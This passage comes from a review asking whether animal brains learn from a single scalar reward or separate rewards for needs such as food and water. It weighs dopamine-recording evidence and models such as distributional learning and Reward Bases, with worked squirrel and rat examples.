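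*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) therefore treats the electrically stimulated fibres and the dopamine neurons as parallel routes that meet at a later stage. The brain may still have a common scale of reward under this model, but it would be downstream of the dopamine neurons, so dopamine recordings would capture only part of what contributes to it.

### A common currency in the cortex

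Many neuroeconomists, including Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher in 2012, have looked for a common currency in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex. Much of the evidence comes from brain scans. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022) describes a meta-analysis in which several areas were active when people valued rewards such as food and money, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was involved when each type of reward was considered separately. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which questions the idea of a common currency, reports that activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people would trade money for a look at attractive faces.

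Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. Activity towards the front of the region followed the lottery's value in both cases, and a program trained on the lotteries people saw could decode the value of those they heard. This is evidence that the region encodes value regardless of how an offer is presented, but it doesn't show that the region values food, water and company on a common scale.

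Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes value, which they define as a single number for the worth of an item on a scale that covers every kind of good. Activity that rises with value may instead reflect something else that also rises, such as attention, arousal or the vigour of a movement. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like a record of preference than a measure of worth. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and some are less active when value is higher. Since experiments usually offer only a few options, neurons that identify the options could appear to encode value by chance.

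Choice also doesn't require a common scale. Someone choosing between two flats could take the cheaper one if the prices differ enough, and otherwise compare sizes. Such a rule can reproduce the choices in the Allais paradox. Hayden and Niv also describe how a swarm of bees chooses a new home. Sites differ in about 20 features, but each scout checks only three or four of these features and recruits other bees if it likes what it finds. The scouts' signals correlate loosely with a site's quality, although no bee has worked out the site's overall value.

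They propose that brains often learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In an *actor-critic* model, the critic learns the value of situations and computes prediction errors, and the actor uses these errors to make some actions more likely and others less so. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the best, but the strengths don't show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

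An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people may learn only which option to favour in a pair, without storing the value of each option. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the losing option. If they had stored the value of each option, they should have chosen the one that sometimes won.

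Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test of a common currency. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice that an animal has never seen together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this. Shizgal and Conover's rats passed a rough behavioural version of the test when they treated sugar and brain stimulation together as worth more than sugar alone. Lak and colleagues found similar dopamine responses to pictures that signalled different rewards of equal value, so those neurons were not simply identifying the pictures. However, no picture in their study signalled the combined rewards of two others.

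Even if Hayden and Niv are right about choice, the brain may still learn from a scalar reward. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning models assume a common scale for reward, because the models have to add different rewards together. Their actor does not store how much juice each action yields, but the critic needs that number to compute its errors.

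## What is the evidence that dopamine neurons send different signals?

Newer recordings show that dopamine neurons differ from one another far more than the early ones suggested. What this means for a single reward depends on which part of the prediction error varies:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Two neurons can use the same reward, r, but produce different errors because they use different predictions, V, or discount factors, γ. If brain regions then received different errors, there would be no broadcast signal, but the animal could still have a single reward. If r itself differed, so that one neuron's error depended on water and another's on danger, the animal might be learning from a vector reward.

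### Several predictions of one reward

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron compares a reward with the same prediction, the average reward in that situation. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested a theory called *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which some neurons compare the reward with a prediction above the average and others with one below it. The theory came from AI research, where it had at least doubled the performance of some systems.

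The variety comes from giving positive and negative errors different weights. A standard learner weights them equally, so its prediction settles at the average. Extra weight on positive errors makes the prediction settle higher, and extra weight on negative errors makes it settle lower. Suppose half the nuts in a wood are worth 2 and half are worth 10. With equal weights, the prediction settles at 6. If positive errors count three times as much, it settles at 8, because 3 × (10 − 8) = 8 − 2. If negative errors count three times as much, it settles at 4.

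| Weight of positive to negative errors | Prediction | Error for a nut worth 2 | Error for a nut worth 7 | Error for a nut worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 8 | −6 | −1 | +2 |
| 1 to 1 | 6 | −4 | +1 | +4 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | −2 | +3 | +6 |

If a nut worth 7 turns up, the error is negative in the first row and positive in the other two. The three predictions together also contain information about how much nuts vary in value, unlike the average alone, which would also be 6 if every nut were worth 6.

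Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from the ventral tegmental area, one of the two main clusters of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Mice received drops of liquid in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. In response to the 5-microlitre drop, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Differences between mice do not explain this, because in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired above their usual rate and 5 fired below it.

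In a second task, three smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Under the standard theory, the response to the 50% smell would fall at the same point between the other two responses in every neuron. But 10 of 31 neurons were significantly "optimistic", with a response to the 50% smell closer to their response to the 90% smell, and 9 were significantly "pessimistic", with a response closer to that for the 10% smell. Chance would produce about three such neurons in total. Nearby neurons that probably supply the reward predictions varied in the same way.

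The theory also links the reward a neuron predicts to how it scales its errors. Neurons that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should need a larger reward before their response turns positive. Dabney and colleagues found this correlation to be strong, and random noise in the recordings would not produce it.

In the task with drops of different sizes, they measured responses from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the reward arrived, leaving out the first part because it was positive for every drop size. The variety therefore appeared mostly after the brief bursts that Schultz described, and the earliest part of the response may be more uniform.

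These results are evidence against the idea that all dopamine neurons carry the same error, but they are consistent with a single reward. In the theory, each drop gives every neuron the same reward r, and only the neurons' predictions differ.

### Several discount factors

Neurons can also differ in how much they discount later rewards. A learner with one discount factor cannot tell a small reward that is near from a larger one that is further off if both have the same value. A second discount factor separates them:

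| Reward | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A nut worth 10, one step away | 9 | 5 |
| A nut worth 12.3, three steps away | 9 | 1.5 |

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found such differences in mice. Each of four smells signalled a different wait for water, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest wait, while in others the response declined gradually as the wait grew longer. Across the 50 neurons analysed, from eight mice, the average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could use the pattern of responses across neurons to estimate when the water was due.

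The researchers also recorded 90 dopamine neurons in 13 mice that moved along a virtual track towards a reward. As the reward approached, activity rose in 53 neurons and fell in 32. Different discount factors can produce both trends. Suppose the value of the mouse's position doubles at each step, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the prediction errors are 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2, so activity rises. With γ = 0.4, they are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8, so it falls. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task had a correlation of 0.45. The discount factor therefore seems to depend partly on the neuron and not only on the task.

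This could explain why the value that animals and people place on a reward tends to drop quickly over the first part of a delay and more slowly after that. A single discount factor would reduce the value by the same proportion at every step. Averaging the values given by two discount factors comes closer to the observed pattern. With γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the average falls by 30% in the first step, 24% in the second and 19% in the third.

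Multiple discount factors may also be useful. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Masset and colleagues simulated a learner in a maze with two branching points, one requiring a far-sighted choice and the other a short-sighted one. The learner made 83% of its choices correctly with one discount factor and 94% with two. But it is unclear how the brain uses the different discount factors. The researchers estimated discounting in mice from how fast they licked in anticipation of a reward, and found no correlation with the discounting in single neurons.

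Pitis showed that objectives with different discount rates are hard to merge into one reward, but the results from Masset and colleagues don't show that animals have such objectives. In their task with smells, the only reward was water, which different neurons discounted at different rates. To give more support to Vamplew and colleagues' argument about time scales, researchers would have to show that animals discount, for example, relief from pain at a different rate from relief from hunger.

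The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes experiments by Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton and colleagues that combine the two kinds of variety. Mice learned smells that predicted rewards of different sizes or after different delays. Among dozens of dopamine neurons, some were more sensitive to immediate rewards and others to delayed ones. Separately, some were optimistic about reward size and others pessimistic. The researchers describe the population as a map of how large a reward might be and when it might come. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to late rewards, but the more optimistic neurons stayed more optimistic than the others.

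Sousa suggests that hungry and full mice could use the same map but weight it differently, with hungry mice favouring small rewards that come soon. This would let an animal adjust to its needs without relearning everything. But the map covers the size and timing of rewards, not their type, so a thirsty animal would need further information to know which were water.

Differences among dopamine neurons do not by themselves rule out a broadcast signal, because each region could receive input from the same mixture of neurons. Measuring dopamine in different parts of the striatum tests this more directly. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that in rats, prediction errors covered the longest periods in the ventral striatum, shorter ones in the dorsomedial striatum and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum. These regions therefore receive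 different signals, though all of their errors could still be computed from the same reward.

### One error in several parts

Dopamine neurons also differ in which features of a situation they respond to. In a 2019 study, Engelhard and colleagues imaged more than 300 dopamine neurons in mice moving through a virtual maze. In addition to reward, different groups of neurons responded to different things, such as visual cues or the mouse's movements. Under the standard theory, all of these neurons should carry the same error signal.

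Lee and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation with their *feature-specific* model of prediction errors. Its main idea is that each dopamine neuron computes an error from only some features of the situation, depending on which inputs it receives (described in Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues, 2024, *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*).

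Suppose the value of a situation is the sum of n parts, V₁ to Vₙ, and each part comes from one feature. The error for feature i is then

δᵢ = r/n + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(state)

Each neuron gets an equal share of the reward but uses only its own part of the prediction. The errors of all the neurons add up to the ordinary error δ, because the shares of reward add up to r and the parts of the prediction add up to V.

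For example, suppose a squirrel has one neuron for sight and one for smell. The sight of a forked branch contributes 6 to its estimate of value, and the smell of a nut contributes 10. The squirrel walks past the branch, so that it can no longer see it but can smell the nut. Then it eats the nut, which is worth only 8. With γ = 0.9, the errors are:

| Event | Sight neuron | Smell neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
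| The branch goes out of sight and the smell begins | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 | +3 |
| The squirrel eats the nut | 4 + 0 − 0 = +4 | 4 + 0 − 10 = −6 | −2 |

A researcher who recorded only the sight neuron would see its activity fall when the squirrel's prospects improved and rise when the nut was disappointing. The neuron would seem to have little to do with reward prediction error, even though the squirrel has one reward and, in total, one error.

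*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites Lee and colleagues as evidence against the assumption of scalar reward. But the reward in their model is still a scalar. The model drops a different assumption, that every dopamine neuron carries the whole prediction error.

The parts make up the ordinary error only where something adds them together. Some of this adding could happen in the fluid between cells, because each fibre releases dopamine at many points, and the dopamine spreads a short distance and mixes with dopamine from other fibres. A region with fibres from many kinds of dopamine neuron might therefore receive something close to the total, while one with fibres only from sight neurons would receive only their part.

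Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found evidence that one region does receive a specialised signal. Their mice turned a small wheel to move a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre, and got sugar water for turning it the correct way. The researchers measured the activity of dopamine neurons' axons, the fibres that carry their signals, in three parts of the striatum. In the dorsomedial striatum, the axons responded to patterns on the side of the screen opposite the side of the brain being measured, even before the mice had received any reward in the task. The response was larger for patterns with more contrast, and it did not fade over 25 presentations. Axons in the other two regions showed little or no such response.

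Mice with stronger early responses later learned more about patterns on that side. When the researchers stimulated the axons while a pattern was on the opposite side, the mice improved on that side relative to the other. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues suggest that the early response gives the region a head start in learning about certain sights, and that the brain has several specialised circuits instead of one global prediction error. This is evidence against a broadcast signal but not against a single reward, since the mice were working for the same sugar water whichever side the pattern was on.

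A simulation shows how a population of neurons could represent a prediction error even though individual neurons do not match it. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, built a network that resembled part of a fruit fly's brain, with 20 dopamine neurons. As a stand-in for evolution and development, they adjusted the network's connections to make it good at learning which smells predicted reward or punishment. They did not specify what the dopamine neurons should do. The neurons came to respond to different aspects of the task, and reward prediction error appeared in their combined pattern of activity. One measure of success can therefore produce a system with many learning signals, much as one measure of fitness led to rewards for both food and water in the simulations by Singh and colleagues.

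### Signals for movement, song and danger

Some dopamine neurons respond to things that are harder to treat as parts of a reward prediction error. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded from 52 dopamine neurons in mice that had learned that a tone predicted a reward two seconds later. They tested statistically which events each neuron's firing followed:

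| Event | Neurons that responded |
|---|---|
| Reward | 16 |
| Tone | 9 |
| Licking | 17 |
| Other movement | 8 |
| None of these | 20 |

The numbers add up to more than 52 because 13 neurons responded to more than one event. Some of the 20 neurons in the last row may have been silent because the reward was fully predictable, as the standard theory predicts. The licking signals are ambiguous too, since they could reflect the movement of the tongue, the feel of the spout or the reward itself.

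The neurons' likely destinations in the striatum explained some of the differences, but their location within the midbrain did not. Avvisati and colleagues checked this by measuring activity in dopamine axons in four mice. Contrary to the standard theory, activity in the dorsolateral and ventrolateral striatum rose after a reward that the mice fully expected. As the theory predicts, it hardly changed in the dorsomedial striatum and the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region at the base of the striatum.

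The first result could still come from a single reward. Avvisati and colleagues fitted a distributional model to their recordings, and the neurons that probably connect to the two lateral regions consistently underestimated reward. If a neuron predicts 6 for a reward that is always worth 10, its error is 4 every time. The regions would receive different signals because these neurons' predictions were too low, even though the reward was the same.

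One suggestion is that dopamine neurons send three kinds of brief signal. The first is the familiar prediction error for how well things are going for the animal as a whole. The second is a prediction error for a score that matters to one circuit, such as how accurately the animal performed a movement. The third is a correction for one particular response, as when a thorn in the paw shows that the animal should have pulled the paw back a moment earlier. A correction contains more information than a reward because it specifies what the right response would have been.

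Songbirds provide good evidence of the second kind. Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) recorded from dopamine neurons in zebra finches while controlling what the birds heard of their own singing. When they distorted a syllable, neurons that send fibres to the song circuit paused. When a bird expected a distortion that did not occur, these neurons fired in a burst. These responses fit a prediction error for the quality of the song, although the birds received no food or water for singing well. Most dopamine neurons in the same part of the midbrain do not send fibres to the song circuit, and most of these did not carry the song error.

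If the song circuit learns from the quality of the song and other circuits learn from food, the bird's brain learns from more than one reward. This is more direct evidence against a single reward than anything in the mouse recordings by Dabney, Masset or Avvisati. A reward that the brain delivers in separate parts, to circuits that learn from them separately, is a vector reward. This holds even if, as a defender of scalar reward could argue, song quality is one part of the bird's total reward and the brain sends that part only to the circuit that can affect it.

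Dopamine may also strengthen habits regardless of their outcome. In 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues reported a dopamine signal for *action prediction error* in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, in mice that had to move left or right depending on a sound. This error is the difference between the action an animal takes and the action it was likely to take in that situation. Suppose a squirrel turns left at a certain tree 70% of the time. When it turns left again, the error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, whether or not it finds a nut. If learning follows this error, the squirrel becomes more likely to turn left there in future.

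An action prediction error has no reward term, so it is not a second reward. Greenstreet and colleagues also found that such errors could not produce reward-guided learning by themselves. These errors make an action more likely because the animal has done it before, so something else has to favour the useful actions first. The researchers propose that reward prediction errors do this in other parts of the striatum, and that action prediction errors then turn the favoured actions into stable habits. The finding is evidence against dopamine neurons broadcasting one signal, but it is compatible with a single reward.

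Danger signals in the same region are more of a problem for the idea of a single reward signal. In 2018, Menegas and colleagues reported that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum in mice rose with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but did not reflect the value of a reward. After the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that connect to this region, mice still backed away from a new or intense stimulus at first but, unlike normal mice, did not keep avoiding it. When the researchers stimulated dopamine axons in this region, mice avoided the option that led to the stimulation.

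In most studies of dopamine, animals return to whatever triggers the stimulation. If there were only one reward, a threat would count as a negative amount of it, and dopamine activity should fall. But dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum rises in response to a threat and reinforces avoidance. Menegas and colleagues concluded that dopamine supports at least two dimensions of learning in the striatum, one for value and one for threat. A mouse must eventually weigh the two to act, but a learner that keeps its objectives separate until it chooses an action has a vector reward.

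Even so, the number of dimensions in a dopamine signal can differ from the number of rewards. Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, simulated a network that had to produce a movement with four components. Over 5,000 attempts, the network learned well when its dopamine neurons carried a separate error for each component, even though dopamine from different neurons mixed as it spread. When all of the simulated striatum received the same dopamine signal, the network did no better than one in which the striatum could not learn.

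The four errors in this simulation were corrections, sent to each part of the network to show how far the movement was from the right one, like a signal that a paw should have moved sooner. An animal could need thousands of such corrections to achieve a single aim, such as reaching a nut. Wärnberg and Kumar also assumed that the midbrain already had the correct errors. This is a large assumption, because an animal still learning a movement may have no way to know what the right one would have been.

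### Food and water inside the body

When monkeys saw pictures that predicted juice or food, Lak and colleagues recorded dopamine responses that seemed to put both rewards on one scale. But the dopamine signals that come after an animal has swallowed food or water seem to fit a single scale less well.

In 2022, Grove and colleagues reported that separate groups of dopamine neurons in the mouse's ventral tegmental area respond to food and water at different stages of digestion. Many followed the body's hydration, which changed tens of minutes after a thirsty mouse drank. Other neurons responded to nutrients in the gut. Information about hydration reached the dopamine neurons through the hypothalamus.

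The researchers then tested whether mice use the later signals to learn. They separated how a fluid tasted from how well it relieved thirst, and the mice quickly learned to prefer the fluid that hydrated them better. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice drank, the mice did not learn this preference. The result contrasts with McFarland's experiment, in which thirsty birds never switched to a key that delivered water directly into the stomach. It also suggests that reward depends on more than the brain's estimate, at the moment of tasting, of what a mouthful will do for the body.

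Hamidi and Deacon cite a 2025 paper by Weber and colleagues for the broader claim that several independent pathways carry rewarding signals from the body to the dopamine system. They present this as evidence against scalar reward, but a scalar reward would also need separate pathways into the system. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, for example, the brain has to measure bodily quantities separately before it can combine them.

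Grove and colleagues' findings are stronger evidence because the separation continues in the dopamine neurons. If every neuron received the combined reward, a neuron that followed hydration should also respond when a hungry animal absorbed nutrients, as long as the animal's condition improved more than it had predicted. The feature-specific model does not easily explain the difference either, because in that model every neuron receives the same share of the reward and only the predictions vary.

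The signals could still lead to a single reward in two ways. Regions that receive dopamine from both groups might add the signals together. Or the neurons might carry the same reward but use different predictions, so that a nutrient error and a hydration error appear at different times. To rule these out, researchers would have to show that the signals for food and water reach different circuits, or that the animal learns only about food from one signal and only about water from the other. The *Reward Bases* model, which gives each type of reward its own error, is one theory of how dopamine neurons could do this.

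### Does dopamine carry a prediction error at all?

All of these interpretations assume that most dopamine signals are some kind of prediction error. In 2022, Jeong and colleagues challenged this by proposing that dopamine helps animals look backwards from a reward to its cause. In the standard theory, a squirrel that sees a forked branch predicts a nut and corrects the prediction afterwards. In Jeong and colleagues' theory, a squirrel that finds a nut works out which events came before nuts more often than chance would explain, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

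The two theories make similar predictions for the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues looked for situations in which their predictions differ. In one, mice received drops of sugar water at unpredictable times. According to the standard theory, the dopamine response to a drop should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and found that the response grew with experience.

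Qian and colleagues, including Naoshige Uchida, who also worked on the studies by Dabney and Masset, published a reply to Jeong and colleagues in 2025. They taught mice that a smell predicted water, then gave them extra water when the smell was absent. The dopamine response to the smell shrank when the extra water came without warning, but not when a different smell came before it. The amount of extra water was the same in both cases, and they found that the theory of Jeong and colleagues did not explain the difference.

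Temporal-difference learning can explain it if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. Cesarano (2026) gives the reasoning for a similar case in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*. Unannounced extra rewards raise the value of waiting between trials, so the smell adds less. Suppose the smell has a value of 9, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the value of waiting rises from 1 to 4. The error when the smell appears then falls from 8.1 − 1 = 7.1 to 8.1 − 4 = 4.1. If another cue announces the extra rewards, that cue gains the value instead, and the value of waiting stays at 1.

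The explanation works, but it depends on which states the researchers assume the animal distinguishes. If they have enough freedom to choose the states, they could make temporal-difference learning fit many results that at first seem to contradict it. This is less of a problem for evidence about how the brain computes the signal.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) provides some evidence. The researchers stimulated neurons in the lateral part of the nucleus accumbens and measured how dopamine neurons responded. If the stimulated neurons carry value, a rise in their activity should produce a burst of dopamine, and it did. Steady stimulation helped distinguish a temporal-difference error from a simple change in value. When value stays at 10, the change in value is zero, but the temporal-difference error with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.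 If value stays at 20, the error is −2. During long stimulation, the dopamine response settled below its normal level, and lower still when the stimulation was stronger. The circuit therefore appears to subtract the current value from a discounted later value, as the theory requires.

In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues let mice choose between actions rewarded only by stimulation of their dopamine neurons, which was paired with a sound. Neurons in the striatum came to reflect the value of each action, as expected if dopamine drives value learning there. But artificial stimulation excites many dopamine neurons at once, so the result doesn't show that they naturally act together.

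Both sides may be partly right, since different dopamine neurons could do different things. Cesarano also mentions recent recordings from single neurons in which part of the supposed learning signal may instead have regulated how vigorously the animal moved. If so, some of the variety among dopamine neurons is unrelated to learning.

If Jeong and colleagues were right about most dopamine neurons, the recordings would no longer show that different rewards enter a single prediction error, and the best physiological evidence for a scalar reward would be much weaker. The animal might still have a single reward, though. A squirrel that looks backwards for the causes of good things still needs to recognise that a nut or a drink is good, and it could use one measure for both or a separate measure for each.

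## What would a brain gain by learning about each kind of reward separately?

Separate dopamine signals for food and water would be useful when an animal's needs change, if its brain also learned about food and water separately. An animal that has learned only how good each option was while it was hungry has to relearn their values when it becomes thirsty. If it has learned how much food and how much water each option brings, it can tell at once which option is now better.

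### One value for each kind of reward

Beren Millidge and colleagues turned this idea into a learning rule in *Reward Bases*. A reward basis is one kind of reward, such as food or water, measured without regard to how much the animal needs it. The learner works like this:

1. It receives a separate reward rᵢ for each kind i, such as 1 for food and 0 for water.
2. It computes a separate prediction error for each kind: δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(state).
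3. It adds a fraction α of each error, called the learning rate, to the matching value Vᵢ.
4. To choose, it multiplies each value by the animal's current need for that kind of reward, mᵢ, and adds the results: V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

The learner therefore has a vector reward, and its needs affect what it chooses but not what it learns. Millidge and colleagues assume the learner knows its needs. They suggest the hypothalamus might set each mᵢ according to the gap between the body's current level and its setpoint.

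If needs never change, separate values bring no advantage, because a sum with fixed weights is equivalent to a single reward. If food counts double, a place with 3 units of food and 2 of water is worth 8 to either kind of learner.

### A hungry rat becomes thirsty

Suppose one lever gives a rat a unit of food and another gives it a unit of water. During training the rat is hungry but not thirsty, so its need for food is 1 and its need for water is 0. The experimenter makes it press both levers many times. Later the rat eats its fill and goes without water, so the two values swap.

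A learner that stores one need-weighted number for each lever has learned that the food lever is worth 1 and the water lever is worth 0. The water lever's true value is now 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each drink closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the stored value after n drinks is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The value is 0.47 after six drinks and 0.52 after seven, so the rat needs seven drinks to pass half the true value. A learner that stores a separate value for each kind of reward has already learned that the water lever gives water, so it switches to that lever before its first drink.

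| | One value: food lever | One value: water lever | Separate values: food lever | Separate values: water lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training, hungry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thirsty, before any press | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thirsty, after seven presses of each | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 1 |

The rat with one value may also take a long time to get its seven drinks. Each press of the food lever now brings nothing it needs, so that lever's value falls to 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, but never reaches zero. If the rat always pressed the lever with the higher value, it would never try the water lever, so it has to make some random choices to find out that water has become worth having.

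Real animals may learn less about rewards they don't need at the time than they do in this example. Millidge and colleagues mention a study in which fish were more likely to choose a stimulus if they had first met it when hungry than when full. In another study, researchers gave animals food after a cue. If the animals had been full during this training, their dopamine neurons later responded to the food but not to the cue, as if the animals had not learned that the cue predicted food.

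To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues describe a second version of the model, in which need also scales the prediction errors, so the learning rate for each kind of reward becomes α × mᵢ². A rat that wasn't thirsty during training would learn nothing about water and would later need the same seven drinks as the rat with one value. With a slight thirst of 0.3, the learning rate for water would be 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, and the rat would need 77 presses in training to learn half the water lever's value. In this version, the rat can switch at once only if it was at least slightly thirsty during a long training period.

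Some experiments do show an immediate change. In one, rats pressed levers for food or sugar, and the researchers then let them fill up on one of the two. When the lever for that reward next appeared, it produced a smaller rise in dopamine than the other lever did, even though the rats had not yet earned that reward while full. Rats that lack salt for the first time change their behaviour just as quickly. Standard temporal-difference learning can't explain either result if it stores one value per lever and ignores the body's state.

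### Evidence from 19 neurons

If the model is right, some dopamine neurons should respond more to cues for one kind of reward than to cues for another. Millidge and colleagues, who included Lak, looked for this in recordings that Lak and colleagues had made while a monkey saw pictures that predicted juice or banana. The new analysis covered 19 neurons from one monkey and five pictures, three for different amounts of juice and two for different amounts of banana. The monkey liked the largest amount of juice best and the larger amount of banana second best.

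Across neurons, the correlation between responses to the pictures for these two favourites was just below zero. If every neuron carried the same error, both pictures should excite all of them, and the neurons that responded most to one should respond most to the other. Two neurons fired much less than usual after the picture for the larger amount of banana. A neuron that tracked only fluid would do this, because banana provides less fluid than the average reward in the experiment.

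In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value on firing depended significantly on the type of reward. Chance would produce about one such neuron. The researchers shuffled the reward types among the trials 1,000 times and never found as many as seven such neurons. Day-to-day changes in the monkey's taste probably don't explain this, because a neuron that favoured juice and one that followed only overall value were recorded on the same day. The neurons' preferences were also similar in the two halves of a session.

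These findings add to those of Lak and colleagues without contradicting them. Value affected the firing of all 19 neurons, and most of them seemed to carry a mixture of food and juice errors. Such a mixture need not prevent the brain from learning about each reward separately. Millidge and colleagues simulated 10 dopamine neurons, each carrying its own mixture of the two errors, and connected them at random to 50 neurons representing the striatum. After 100,000 trials, the network's output was close to a picture's value when the simulated animal needed that type of reward, and close to zero when it did not.

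Millidge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and the small sample is only one of its limits. The monkey's needs didn't change, so the recordings can't test whether the brain weights rewards by need. The neurons were also responding to pictures, so they may have differed in their predictions rather than their rewards. In the feature-specific model by Lee and colleagues, for example, a neuron could favour juice because it received the part of the prediction that came from the juice pictures.

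Fruit flies are a closer match. Different dopamine neurons in the fly's brain respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli, and they connect mostly to other neurons in their own compartment. The mammalian brain could have a similar arrangement, because each dopamine neuron's fibres branch widely but reach on average only 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain.

### How a learner with one reward could keep up

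A defender of scalar reward can reply that the rat with one value fails because it stores too little, not because it has only one reward. Suppose the rat learns that one lever gives food and the other gives water. When it becomes thirsty, it can estimate how much reward each outcome would bring in its present state and press the water lever at once. This is *model-based* learning, in which the learner plans using a model of what its actions lead to. The reward can be a single number throughout, such as the reduction in a combined drive.

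The planner needs an estimate of what water is worth to a thirsty animal. If it could learn this only by drinking when thirsty, planning would not help a rat that had never been thirsty. A learner with separate values has the same problem, because it needs the right weight for water when the animal is thirsty. Either kind of learner would need a built-in rule that links the body's state to reward.

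Another solution is to store one value for every combination of lever and bodily state. This works if the rat has pressed the levers while thirsty before. However, *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that the computational burden grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. If the rat distinguishes ten levels of each need, two needs give 100 bodily states and six needs give a million.

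A third solution, the *successor representation*, stores how often each situation leads to each other one and combines this with the current rewards. Millidge and colleagues tested it in a simulated room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. Each time the valuable object changed, it did about as well as a learner with separate values, whereas one with a single stored value had to relearn the room. But the successor representation needed 36 × 36 = 1,296 stored numbers, compared with 36 × 3 = 108 for separate values.

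Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may plan in such tasks. But they argue that planning is complex and probably depends on the cortex, and that fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. A simpler method would therefore be useful even to an animal that can plan.

### When separate values mislead

Mahajan and Seymour (2025) show in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* that separate values can also lead an animal to the wrong choice. Suppose a squirrel is equally hungry and thirsty. One path leads to a fork, where it can turn left for 10 units of food or right for 10 units of water, but not both. Another path leads to a garden with 6 units of each.

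| Path | Food value | Water value | Sum | What the squirrel can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Garden | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The squirrel chooses the fork, although the garden is better. It adds a food value of 10, which is correct only if it will turn left, to a water value of 10, which is correct only if it will turn right. This error affects Q-learning, a common method that calculates each reward's value as if the best choices for that reward will follow. In Mahajan and Seymour's own example, with two juices, the better path is worth 4.5 and the other 3.5, but the summed values are both 5, so the learner picks at random.

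The Reward Bases model avoids this mistake because its values reflect what the animal actually does later, but that creates a different problem when needs change. During a dry summer, the squirrel always turns right at the fork, so its estimate of the food it will get by going there falls towards zero. When it is hungry again, it no longer expects food on that path, so it can't switch at once. Neither problem shows up in the two-lever task, because that task has only one step.

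Mahajan and Seymour propose another way to learn separate values, which penalises departures from default behaviour. In a simulated building with four rooms and three goals, they changed which goal was valuable every 1,000 episodes. Their method earned more reward than the others they tried, including a version of separate learning like that in Reward Bases. They accept that full planning would also solve the problem, but it would take a lot of computation. A planner with one reward would compare 10 with 12 and go to the garden.

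### Simulated animals with four needs

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) directly compared a single reward with separate ones in a simulated animal with four bodily needs. The animal moved around a grid containing four resources, each most plentiful in a different place, and could see only nearby squares. Each bodily level started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5, and fell by 0.004 at each of the 30,000 steps in a run.

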